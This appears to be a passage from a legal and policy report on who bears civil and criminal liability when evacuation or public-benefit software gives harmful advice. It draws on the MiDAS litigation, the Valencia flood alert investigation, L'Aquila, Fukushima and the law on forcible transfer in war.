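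1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a design is a discretionary government function, and that suppliers facing such claims would charge the government more to cover them. Appeals courts disagree on whether the defence covers civilian equipment. One has applied it to an ambulance, while the court that covers California and Hawaii has confined it to military products.

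No court appears to have applied the government contractor defence to an evacuation model. If a federal agency told the supplier to use a particular road file, assume three people per car and recommend evacuation when the chance of fire reached 5%, the supplier could argue that each of those choices was the government's. An instruction to "predict clearance times accurately" would not be precise enough. In 2010 an appeals court refused the defence to a firm that had dug beside the New Orleans floodwalls before Hurricane Katrina, because the Army Corps of Engineers had not told it precisely how to refill the holes. The firm won at trial three years later on other grounds.

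Machine learning makes precise specification harder, because nobody specifies the numbers inside a trained model. The supplier's best argument would be that the agency examined and approved the training data and test results. That argument is persuasive for a weakness that the tests revealed, such as poor accuracy at night, but much less so for one that neither side noticed. A supplier that knew of the weakness and did not disclose it would lose the defence.

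The defence in *Boyle* protects federal interests, but most American evacuation software belongs to counties and cities, so their suppliers would need a similar defence under state law.

### Cahoo v. SAS

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. In March 2017, five people whom Michigan had accused of benefit fraud used it to sue agency officials and three companies. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, SAS Institute had supplied fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions had run the project office. Patti Jo Cahoo said she had lost her home after a false accusation. Khadija Cole said she first learned of the accusation against her from a letter demanding a $29,000 penalty.

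Lawson allowed the claims because the companies were "entwined" with the agency. In his January 2022 ruling, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, he wrote that FAST and CSG employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. Merely selling to the state does not make a company part of it, so a firm that sold a finished program and left would be much harder to sue this way.

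CSG asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Lawson refused in 2018, reasoning that a company in a competitive market could have negotiated who bore the risk, sought an indemnity or bought insurance. But he dismissed the claims against the companies' individual employees because the complaint did not explain what each had done.

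The officials appealed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit allowed only the claim that the state had taken people's property without due process to proceed, and denied the officials immunity at that stage. The court noted that "MiDAS did not create itself" in rejecting their attempt to blame the computer.

The companies then argued that they had not caused the harm, since the agency made the decisions. Lawson rejected this argument in March 2021, in the earlier *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, holding that a jury could find them responsible if the agency's errors were foreseeable. The state had relied on CSG to draft the tender, which required software that could decide cases "without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended spreading earnings evenly over time when better information was missing. In its favour, CSG had proposed clearer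 questionnaires, but the agency ignored the proposal.

Lawson compared CSG to a probation officer whose recommendation a judge naturally adopts without checking. If other courts accept the comparison, a supplier of evacuation software cannot assume that an official's approval breaks the causal link between the software's advice and the harm. Swiss officers followed 97% of an algorithm's placements, which would be good evidence that approval was foreseeable.

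FAST's position was stronger, because the agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before it hired the company. But FAST had built that policy into MiDAS and kept the system running. It had also promised in its contract that its letter templates would meet legal requirements for delivery, and Lawson counted the promise against it. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith, but Lawson held that this defence protects people who relied on the law as it then stood, not on a client's instructions.

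By June 2023 Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to grant immunity to the last two officials still being sued. The evidence showed that the state had sent these four plaintiffs notices and offered them appeals before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The majority added that it would have ruled the same way if staff had made the findings.

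Claims against FAST and CSG survived that ruling, but the plaintiffs dropped them in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). No jury decided whether the companies were liable. The thousands of other people accused through MiDAS gained nothing directly from the case.

The rulings would be most useful against a company that helps a state seize money from disaster survivors. They would help less when a warning system fails to raise an alarm, because the US Constitution generally gives people no right to state protection from a danger that the state did not create.

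### An outdated road map

Suppose the earlier town with 2,000 cars had a second road out and each road carried 1,000 cars an hour. The town could then clear in one hour instead of two. A bridge on the second road closed in March, but the evacuation model still uses January's map. The commander relies on the model's one-hour estimate and orders an evacuation 90 minutes before a fire is due. When the fire arrives, 500 cars are still in the queue, and four people die.

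Who is mainly at fault depends on how the closure failed to reach the model.

| What investigators find | Who is mainly at fault |
|---|---|
| The data provider received the closure notice and left it off its April map | Data provider |
| The April map was correct, but the supplier never loaded it | Supplier |
| The supplier sent the April map, but the agency put off installing it | Agency |
| The agency knew about the closure and told nobody | Agency, and the supplier if it never asked for closures |
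| The fire closed the bridge ten minutes before the order | Perhaps nobody, unless the software had no way to enter a closure |

Under the EU directive, the families would not have to apportion fault. If the supplier built the map into its product, it is liable for defects in both, and an agency's mistake does not reduce what it owes them. The supplier cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because a manufacturer remains responsible for missing safety updates within its control. The state-of-knowledge defence would also fail, since anyone could have discovered that the bridge was closed. The supplier's strongest defence would concern the delayed installation, because the update had already left its control.

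Suing the data provider is harder. The directive's recitals exclude pure information, and the EU Court of Justice had already held in 2021 that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A map file sold once may therefore count as information. A live feed of road closures is more likely to count as a "related service", which the directive treats as a component. The recitals give traffic data for a navigation system as an example.

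### Contract terms that shift the cost

A supplier that has paid the families can try to recover shares from the others. In this example, the claims total €10 million, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the supplier, 40% to the agency and 10% to the data provider. The table applies if national law lets the supplier recover the agency's share.

| Contract term | Supplier pays | Agency pays | Data provider pays |
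|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5 million | €4 million | €1 million |
| A €100,000 cap on the data provider's liability | €5.9 million | €4 million | €0.1 million |
| The agency indemnifies the supplier against all claims | Nothing | €9 million | €1 million |

The families receive €10 million in each case, because the directive forbids contracts from limiting liability to injured people. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, only determines whether the company or the taxpayer pays. An agency that indemnifies its supplier also removes much of the supplier's financial reason to update the map. US federal agencies generally cannot promise unlimited indemnities, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not approved.

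A liability cap matters most when victims' families sue the agency first. Suppose the agency pays them €10 million and the supplier's share is €5 million. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of €500,000, the agency can recover only that amount. A better contract would set a separate, higher cap for deaths and require the supplier to carry insurance for that amount. Small companies may be unable to buy that much cover, so insisting on it may reduce the number of bidders.

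Without access to the logs, no one can prove which row of the first table applies. The contract should entitle the agency to the inputs, map version and recommendation for each incident, in a format it can read without the supplier's help, even after the contract ends or the company fails.

Audit rights can prevent such a failure. Every month, staff could check whether the model included 20 recent road closures from the highway department's records, which would have exposed the missing bridge by April. Unlike COA's agreement with GeoMatch's developers, the contract should allow audit results to be published and shown to staff.

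Suppliers often add a contract clause under which their output is "advice only" and the agency remains responsible for every decision. The clause may defeat a contract claim by the agency, but it does not bind evacuees, who never signed it. A court could still consider it, along with the sales brochure and commanders' training, as part of how the supplier presented the product. If commanders learned from both the brochure and the training to act within a minute of a recommendation, the supplier could hardly have expected them to check the map first.

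## Criminal liability of officials for deaths

A contract can determine whether the supplier or the agency pays compensation for a disaster, but it cannot protect an official from criminal liability. Because a conviction can lead to prison, prosecutors have to prove much more than a family suing for compensation does. No court appears to have convicted an official over deaths that followed an AI system's recommendation or missed alarm. The closest cases concern late warnings and disputed forecasts.

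The usual charge is negligent homicide. Because the officials in these cases mostly failed to act, prosecutors in many countries have to prove homicide by omission, which has four elements.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The first element is a guarantor position, a legal duty to prevent the harm. infoLibre's *El Tribunal Superior blinda (por ahora) a Mazón* quotes Article 11 of Spain's Penal Code, under which failing to prevent a death counts as causing it only if the person broke a special legal duty and the failure was equivalent to causing the death. The duty must come from a legal source such as a statute, not from morality alone. An officer whom the flood plan puts in charge may therefore commit homicide by failing to act, but a neighbour who sees the river rising and phones nobody does not.

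The danger must also have been foreseeable, and countries differ on whether this depends on what the official actually knew. In *R v Rose* (2017), an English optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and the boy later died of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction. It held that the risk of death must have been serious and obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job. An English duty officer who never opened the flood software might escape conviction for the same reason, unless a weather warning or a phone call had already revealed the danger. But under the European right to life, a state can be responsible for failing to act on a danger that it ought to have known about.

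Countries differ on how serious a breach must be to count as a crime. England requires gross negligence, meaning conduct so bad that a jury considers it criminal. Spain punishes serious negligence with one to four years in prison and a less serious form with a fine. Germany and Japan can punish ordinary negligence, so the same lapse by a duty officer could be a crime in Germany but not in England.

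Finally, the prosecutor must prove that acting would have saved the victim. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a man had failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took drugs at a music festival. An expert put her chance of surviving with prompt treatment at 90%. The Court of Appeal still quashed his conviction, because the 10% chance that she would have died anyway left reasonable doubt.

This standard is very hard to meet after a flood. Suppose ten victims each had a 70% chance of surviving if the evacuation order had come earlier. As the earlier example showed, all ten families could win compensation in some countries. But a criminal court could not convict anyone, because it could not be sure that an earlier order would have saved any particular victim. This is true even though, if their chances were independent, the probability that it would have saved at least one of them is 1 − 0.3¹⁰,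 or more than 99.999%.

### The Valencia phone alert

On 29 October 2024, a storm caused floods that killed 234 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government could send a message to every phone in an area through a system called ES-Alert, and it sent the first one at 8:11 p.m. The case does not involve AI, but a judge is now examining in detail whether officials committed a crime by warning people too late.

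| 29 October 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | The national weather agency has a red warning in force |
| Just after 3 p.m. | Regional television reports that the Poyo ravine has overflowed upstream |
| 5 p.m. | The emergency coordination centre, known as Cecopi, meets |
| About 7:30 p.m. | Water enters the town of Benetússer |
| 8:11 p.m. | Phones receive the alert |
| 8:57 p.m. | The latest time at which, in the judge's view, a better message could have saved lives in the district of La Torre |

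Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the investigating judge in the town of Catarroja, has two suspects: Salomé Pradas, then regional minister for justice and the interior, and Emilio Argüeso, then her deputy for emergencies. Both lost their posts within weeks of the flood. According to Cuatro's *La jueza que investiga la DANA imputa a la exconsellera Salomé Pradas*, Ruiz Tobarra named them as suspects in March 2025 and called the alert "late and erroneous". She thought the coordination centre should have met on the morning of the flood, since forecasters had announced the storm and the University of Valencia had already cancelled all its activities. She refused to name several emergency staff and the head of the national river authority as suspects.

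Pradas and Argüeso have argued that national bodies did not give them enough information. Ruiz Tobarra replied that there was plenty, and that officials had ignored it, misunderstood it or failed to act on it. An automated river-monitoring system was supplying flow figures every few minutes and sending them by email, as infoLibre's *La jueza de la dana atribuye una "grosera negligencia" a la exconsellera* reports, and the regional emergency centre had access to them. This is the part of the case closest to AI, because if emails from a sensor network show that a danger was foreseeable, a flood model's output on the same screen should too.

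The officials may still have struggled to use the information they had. Infobae's *La jefa de Policía Autonómica dice a la jueza de dana* (2026) reports that Marisol Conde, the head of the regional police, testified in November 2026 that colleagues who had joined the meeting described uncertainty and contradictory information. Their main worry was a dam at Forata. Conde did not attend, so her evidence is second-hand, but it plausibly shows how people watching one hazard can miss another.

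Arguments about wording caused part of the delay. Ballester (2026) reports in *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* that officials debated whether to confine people to their homes and replaced words that some of them thought too Catalan. Videos from the meeting show Pradas giving instructions about the text, although she had presented it as a matter for technical staff. The technician whose login sent the alert also testified that the alert needed Pradas's approval. Ruiz Tobarra regards this as proof that Pradas was in command.

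### Why the president is not a suspect

Carlos Mazón, then president of the regional government, spent most of that afternoon at lunch in a restaurant. Because he is a member of the regional parliament, only the region's high court can investigate him. On 24 February 2026 Ruiz Tobarra asked that court to do so in a 109-page request. *La jueza de la dana pide al TSJCV que investigue a Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) reports her argument that he too had been a guarantor and that his negligence had "lasted for long hours".

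The high court's five judges refused unanimously on 16 March. laSexta's *El TSJCV descarta imputar a Mazón y devuelve la causa* reports that they found that the regional laws on government and civil protection, and the flood plan, put the minister responsible for emergencies in sole command. The president could have taken over by declaring a "catastrophic emergency", but he never did. The judges also considered whether he had actively delayed the alert. His chief of staff had messaged Pradas telling her not to confine anyone, but the judges thought it was only conjecture that this showed Mazón's involvement.

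On this reasoning, a leader who stays out of an emergency runs less criminal risk than one who takes charge. This is uncomfortable, but the alternative is worse because officials would learn only after a disaster that they had been under a criminal duty. If a government buys evacuation software, its emergency plan should therefore name the person who must act on the software's recommendations. Otherwise, a prosecutor may be unable to find a guarantor.

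The high court confirmed its refusal on 27 April. On causation, it relied on a Supreme Court ruling that had ended criminal complaints about the government's handling of Covid-19, according to Levante-EMV's *El TSJCV acude al precedente de la covid para rechazar la imputación* (2026). The evidence must link the failure to each victim's death, and showing that a better decision would have reduced the number of deaths is not enough. Ruiz Tobarra accepted that Mazón had no duty to coordinate the response. Antena 3's *La jueza de la DANA asume la decisión del TSJCV* reports that she wrote that the guarantors were the directors of the flood plan.

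### Would another message have saved them?

In September 2026 Mazón's lawyer went through 42 deaths to argue that the 8:11 p.m. message would not have saved people who died later, because it advised them only to avoid travelling, without telling them to go upstairs. According to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón*, Ruiz Tobarra answered that this defence incriminated Pradas, who had approved the message. She added that officials had failed to use other ways of warning people, especially where it was not raining.

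In another order that month, she found that both suspects were guarantors with a duty to prevent deaths and injuries. She also accused Pradas of evading responsibility for the "vital" monitoring of the Poyo ravine, Marco (2026) reports in *La jueza de la dana reprocha a Pradas la "elusión de responsabilidades"*.

An order made public on 13 October dealt with La Torre, a district on the edge of the city of Valencia. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber* (2026) reports that Ruiz Tobarra found "clear indications" that all the deaths there were avoidable. She described how individual victims died, which is closer to what the high court had asked for. Some had gone down to garages, two were coming home from work, and a man with reduced mobility died in his own home. One draft of the alert, number 706, had told people to stay at home, and nobody has yet explained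 why the wording changed.

Different messages would have helped different victims. "Stay at home" might have kept people out of the garages and the street, but the man with reduced mobility was already at home. "Go upstairs" would have been better advice for him, but he might have needed help. The two workers may have been on the road before any message officials could reasonably have sent at 8 p.m. A court could therefore convict for some deaths and acquit for others, depending on when each victim received the alert and where they were.

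La Torre is a good place for the prosecution to start because the 8:11 alert arrived 46 minutes before the judge's cut-off, so people there still had time to follow better advice. In Benetússer, where 11 people died, the water arrived about 40 minutes before the alert and was a metre and a half deep by the time the alert came. Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana* reports that the mayor, Eva Sanz, told the judge on 2 December 2026 that an earlier message about garages and upper floors would have saved many lives. That is probably true, but it is the kind of general statement that the high court held to be insufficient.

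Nobody has yet stood trial. "Clear indications" are enough to continue an investigation, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that Ruiz Tobarra, with the prosecutors' support, extended the investigation by six months from 30 October 2026. She is still hearing witnesses and waiting for forensic reports. In April 2027 she could extend the investigation again, close it or move the case towards trial.

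### Forecasts on trial

The case against Mazón failed because he had no guarantor position. Three cases in other countries about forecasts failed, wholly or mostly, on the other elements of criminal liability.

By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. On 31 March, six scientific and technical experts met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, De Bernardinis said that the tremors were not dangerous because they were releasing energy, which is scientifically wrong. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that false reassurance had persuaded some residents to stay indoors that night, when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor. They did not accuse the seven men of failing to predict the earthquake.

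In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in 2014, finding that they had not breached the standards of their science and were not responsible for the interview. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both results in 2015. A forecaster who honestly reports a low probability therefore faces much less legal risk than an official who presents it as a promise of safety. An official who told a town that "the model has ruled out a flood" when the model had estimated a 5% chance would be in a similar position to De Bernardinis.

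The Japanese case depended on how much weight to give an estimate of tsunami height. In 2008 engineers used a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, an executive at the plant's operator, TEPCO, asked a civil engineering society to study the method instead of ordering protective works. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced the indictment of Muto and two other former executives. The charge concerned 44 patients from a hospital and a nursing facility who escaped the radiation but died after the evacuation.

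The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to require such a drastic step. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in 2024. In a 2022 civil case, a court found the same assessment reliable and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, but an appeals court overturned that order in June 2025.

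Like the cost-loss rule for evacuations, this reasoning requires stronger evidence for more costly measures. It would protect a mayor who refused to evacuate a city when the only evidence for doing so was one untested model. It would give much less protection to a mayor who neglected a cheap step, such as phoning the observers upstream.

Forecasts for Germany's Ahr valley changed repeatedly during the flood of 14 July 2021. That afternoon the state environment agency forecast that the river at Altenahr would rise above 5 metres, well over the previous record of 3.7. Early that evening it lowered the forecast to about 4 metres, then raised it to almost 7 by about 8:20 p.m. The district did not tell people living within 50 metres of the river to leave until about 11:09 p.m. About 135 people died in the valley, including the 12 residents of the home in Sinzig.

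Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the head of the district, Jürgen Pföhler, and the leader of its crisis team. An expert found serious weaknesses in how the district organised its disaster response. But in April 2024 the prosecutors closed the case without charges, partly because they could not prove that earlier warnings or evacuations would have saved any particular victim. They also considered the scale of the flood hard to foresee. Relatives of the dead challenged the decision.

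Both the lowered and the raised forecasts would matter if software had recommended the evacuation. An officer who relied on the 4-metre figure at 7 p.m. might have a good defence, but would have a poor one if they had not checked the forecast again by 9 p.m. Prosecutors would need a record of every version of the forecast and when each reached the officer.

Some convictions survive appeal. After Storm Xynthia drowned 29 people in the French seaside town of La Faute-sur-Mer in 2010, a court found that the mayor, René Marratier, had known about the flood risk for years and hidden it from residents. He had also allowed building in the danger area and made no rescue plan. In 2016 an appeals court upheld his conviction but reduced his four-year prison sentence to a two-year suspended term. The evidence of what he knew was much clearer than in the Japanese or German cases, and he had years to act.

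### Following or rejecting the software

Suppose a program advises a duty officer on whether to evacuate a town. Here, the advice is right if following it would lead to fewer deaths that night, and wrong if following it would lead to more deaths or only cause needless trouble. No court has decided such a case, so the results below come from reasoning about how the four elements would apply.

| What the officer did | Example | Punishable? |
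|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | The town leaves before the flood, and two people die in a crash on the way out | No, unless the officer ran the evacuation very carelessly |
| Followed wrong advice | A frozen gauge makes the program advise against an order, and five people drown | Only if the officer had good reason to doubt the advice |
| Rejected right advice | The program recommends an order, the officer refuses, and five people drown | Possibly, if the officer had no sound reason |
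| Rejected wrong advice | The program recommends an order, the officer refuses, and the river stays within its banks | No, because nobody died |

A reasonable evacuation order is not a crime just because people die during or after the evacuation. An officer could still be guilty because of how the evacuation was run, for example if they sent bedridden patients on a ten-hour bus journey without nurses.

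An officer who follows wrong advice has a good defence if there was no sign of the error. Each sign weakens that defence, such as a red weather warning, calls from flooded streets or an earlier report that the gauge had failed. In Valencia, television showed the overflow upstream two hours before the coordination centre met. An officer who could see that broadcast could not rely on a screen showing a normal river. If there were no such signs, attention should turn to the people who knew the gauge was faulty and left it in service.

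An officer who rejects a correct recommendation to evacuate runs the greatest risk of criminal liability, because the recommendation shows that the officer knew of the danger. But it does not prove the other elements of the offence. The officer may have had a sound reason to reject it, for example that the program had recommended evacuating the same street every night that week and the street had stayed dry. The prosecutor would also have to prove that a particular victim would have received the order, obeyed it and got out in time.

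Rejecting wrong advice is never negligent homicide, even if the officer had a terrible reason for rejecting it. An officer who refuses to read any recommendation is equally careless whether or not it floods that night, but negligent homicide requires a death. If no one dies, misconduct offences and disciplinary rules can still apply.

These results strengthen the incentive, described earlier, to accept whatever the software recommends. Suppose the program is wrong on 10 nights out of 100. An officer who overrules it 10 times, correctly on six and mistakenly on four, reduces the number of errors from 10 to 8. But those four mistakes are the cases in which a prosecutor can show the court that the officer rejected a correct recommendation. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes more errors but runs less risk of prosecution. Prosecutors could correct this by asking what else the officer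 knew, whether the officer accepted or rejected the recommendation, and by not treating a rejection as proof of negligence.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the officer is innocent because nobody could have noticed the error, it may seem that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this conclusion in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A manufacturer can do that for a machine that follows fixed rules, but a machine that learns from its surroundings changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

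The argument fits evacuation software only partly. Most forecasting models do not keep learning while in use, so an agency can test the exact version it will run. A manager can often predict the kind of mistake a model will make, even if nobody may be able to predict an individual one. If tests show that a model misses one night-time flood in five, a manager who runs it at night without a second check can foresee that people may drown. Similarly, Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that military commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because they control whether and where to use it. On this view, the people who chose, tested and set up the system remain responsible.

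When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, adding that people also use the computer as a scapegoat and treat bugs as inevitable. The Valencia defence raises the same problem without any AI. In February 2026, Ruiz Tobarra complained that the defendants were using the failures of every level of government, including their own technicians, as a reason to close the case, according to Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana* (2026).

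Gross negligence can be hard to prove even when causation is clear. Suppose the data provider's gauge stopped updating, the supplier's code read the stuck gauge as normal, a manager ignored two fault reports and the duty officer did not check conditions outside. If any one of them had done the job properly, the town would have received its evacuation order, so each lapse contributed to the deaths. But each may be too ordinary to count as gross negligence, and criminal law generally doesn't combine several people's minor faults into one serious one.

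The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing 193 people, and an inquiry blamed carelessness at every level of the ferry company. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because English law then allowed a conviction only if a senior person in the company was personally guilty. Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury consider how an organisation's senior managers collectively ran it.

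Prosecutors may otherwise charge the person nearest to the machine, the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of safety operators from two to one.

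### Prosecuting the state itself

Prosecuting the public body avoids singling out an individual, but many countries do not allow it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. It chose whom to check partly with a risk-scoring model that took account of whether applicants were Dutch citizens. In 2020 the finance ministry reported the tax authority to prosecutors for suspected discrimination and for demanding money that people did not owe.

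Dutch prosecutors refused in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The authority is part of the state, and the Dutch Supreme Court had held in 1994, in a case about a fuel leak at the Volkel air base, that the state cannot be prosecuted. The prosecutors also saw no evidence of crimes by individual officials. A Dutch ministry would have the same immunity if its software unlawfully refused disaster relief. Under a 1998 ruling, towns and provinces are immune only for tasks that the law reserves for public bodies. Ordering an evacuation would probably be such a task, but running a bus to the shelter would not. The Dutch Senate rejected a bill to abolish the immunity in 2015.

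Defenders of state immunity from prosecution usually argue that a fine would only move public money from one account to another, and that ministers answer to parliament. The point about fines is fair, but a trial can also establish facts and publicly declare that a body broke the law. Immunity is harder to defend after deaths, because the right to life sometimes requires a prosecution. A state can meet that duty by prosecuting individuals, unless its immunity also protects those who gave the orders, as the Dutch rule can.

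Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows the prosecution of government departments and police forces. However, it excludes public policy decisions, including how to allocate public money, and most aspects of how emergency services respond to emergencies. A decision to buy a cheap flood model would probably fall under the first exclusion, and a late rescue under the second.

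### Punishing the breach without proving the death

A prosecutor can win a misconduct case without proving the hardest element, that someone would have survived if the official had acted properly. In England, the common law offence of misconduct in public office covers an official who wilfully neglects a duty so badly that it amounts to an abuse of the public's trust. The offence is vague, and in 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended replacing it.

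The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the British government introduced in September 2025, would create new offences for public officials. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and police blamed the fans. One offence would cover seriously improper acts by people in public office, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Another, with a maximum of fourteen years, would cover officials who breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury, whether the breach causes such harm or only creates a significant risk of it. If an officer ignored a flood recommendation and people died, the prosecutor would then not need to show which of the victims would have lived.

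In theory, this would also cover the officer who ignored a recommendation on a dry night. It would be hard to decide which officials have such a duty and how serious the breach must be. An officer overloaded with false alarms should not face prison for missing one alert. The wilful forms of misconduct fit a different kind of case, in which officials keep using a system after learning that it is unlawful, as the Robodebt claimants alleged.

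### Over-evacuation and silence

Some emergency managers worry that officials who fear prosecution will evacuate everyone at the first sign of danger. The effect would differ between places. In the town from the earlier example, officials who dread a false alarm would order an evacuation too late, so some fear of prosecution might move them closer to the right threshold.

The same fear could lead to deaths at the care home, where moving the residents was more dangerous than keeping them there. Drownings will lead to a criminal investigation, but if three residents die in the weeks after a move, their deaths may be attributed to pneumonia and nobody will investigate. An official thinking only about prosecution would therefore move them. Prosecutors and courts could reduce this pressure by accepting a documented decision to keep frail residents in place as reasonable, even if the home then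 floods.

There is some evidence that prosecutions change behaviour. In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, Italian authorities warned that a strong earthquake might hit the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. Thousands of people spent the night outside, and no strong earthquake followed. The authorities may simply have been cautious, and a night outside is minor compared with the risk. But some Italian scientists also drew back from advising the government. The head of the Major Risks Commission resigned the day after the verdict, saying that its members could not work calmly under the threat of prosecution.

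Officials may also stop writing things down. In Valencia, Ruiz Tobarra is still trying to recover the WhatsApp messages of Mazón's chief of staff from the day of the flood. Security camera footage from the regional government's headquarters is gone because, Conde testified, the hard disk overwrites itself every 15 days to comply with data protection law. Deleting software logs after 15 days would likewise help a guilty official and harm an innocent one who needs them to show what was on the screen.

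Aviation deals with the conflict by running two inquiries. Under international rules, safety investigators look for causes without assigning blame, while prosecutors gather their own evidence. Courts can see the safety investigators' interviews only after weighing the harm to future investigations. A similar arrangement for disaster software would let a duty officer tell the engineers that nobody read the alarms because there were too many. The engineers could then fix the problem before the next storm, whether or not anyone was charged.

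## Evacuation in war and the crime of forcible transfer

An official who orders an unnecessary evacuation rarely commits a crime in peacetime, but in war the same order can be a war crime. Armies have often used "evacuation" to empty land of people they did not want there, so international law bans them from moving civilians by force and allows evacuation only as an exception. No court appears to have applied these rules to an evacuation that software recommended.

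### When an army may move civilians

Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in occupied territory. It bans forcible transfer, which means unlawfully forcing people from where they are lawfully present to another place in the same territory, and deportation, which takes them across a border. An occupying army may evacuate an area only if the security of the population or "imperative military reasons" demand it. The army must, as far as practicable, provide proper accommodation, move people in safe and healthy conditions and keep families together. It must return them home as soon as hostilities in that area have ceased.

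Suppose an occupying army expects a ten-day tank battle in a valley. It may move 2,000 villagers to heated schools 20 kilometres away, but it must bring them back when the battle ends, even if the war continues elsewhere. If it keeps them out because an empty valley is easier to patrol, the evacuation becomes a forcible transfer.

How strong a reason must be to count as "imperative" is disputed. Human Rights Watch's *Hopeless, Starving, and Besieged* (2024), a report on displacement in Gaza, argues that evacuation must be a last resort and that the army must need it for an operation whose failure would threaten its whole objective in the war. Many military lawyers would probably accept a weaker reason. In the *Stakić* case (2006), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an accused cannot justify displacement by citing a humanitarian crisis that his own unlawful conduct created.

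For civil wars, Article 17 of Additional Protocol II (1977) forbids ordering civilians to move "for reasons related to the conflict", with the same two exceptions. It requires satisfactory shelter, hygiene, health, safety and nutrition. It does not mention return, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers that customary law gives displaced people a right to return voluntarily and safely once the reasons for moving them have ended.

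Article 17 does not prohibit a government from evacuating a rebel district because a river is about to flood. But if a flood model gave ten villages the same risk and the government cleared only the four that supported the rebels, a prosecutor could argue that the flood was a pretext.

### Warnings and orders

An army that plans an attack must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. The rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as Israel. A warning helps people avoid a particular attack, whereas an evacuation order requires them to leave an area. For example, "We will strike this building at 6 p.m., so stay 300 metres away" is a warning, but "Everyone south of the river must leave immediately" looks more like an order, even if the army calls it a warning.

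The label matters because an army that warns civilians is fulfilling a duty, but it needs one of the two justifications to order an evacuation. A warning that covers a wide area can still be honest, since an army about to fight across a whole town may have no smaller area to name. Whether the army then fought there would be good evidence of whether the warning was honest. Civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection whether they were warned or ordered to leave.

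### What a prosecutor must prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the most serious international crimes, can treat unlawful displacement as any of three crimes.

| | War crime, international conflict | War crime, civil war | Crime against humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Unlawfully deporting or transferring at least one protected person | Ordering a civilian population to move, with the power to make it happen | Forcing people out of an area where they are lawfully present |
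| Setting | A war between states, or an occupation | An armed conflict inside one state | War or peace |
| Further requirement | A link to the conflict | Reasons related to the conflict | A widespread or systematic attack on civilians, under a state's or organisation's policy |
| Defence | Security of the population or imperative military reasons | The same | Any ground that international law permits |

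Under the ICC's rules, a threat or fear of violence can make a transfer forcible even without physical force, so a family that leaves after a text message and a night of bombing may have had no real choice.

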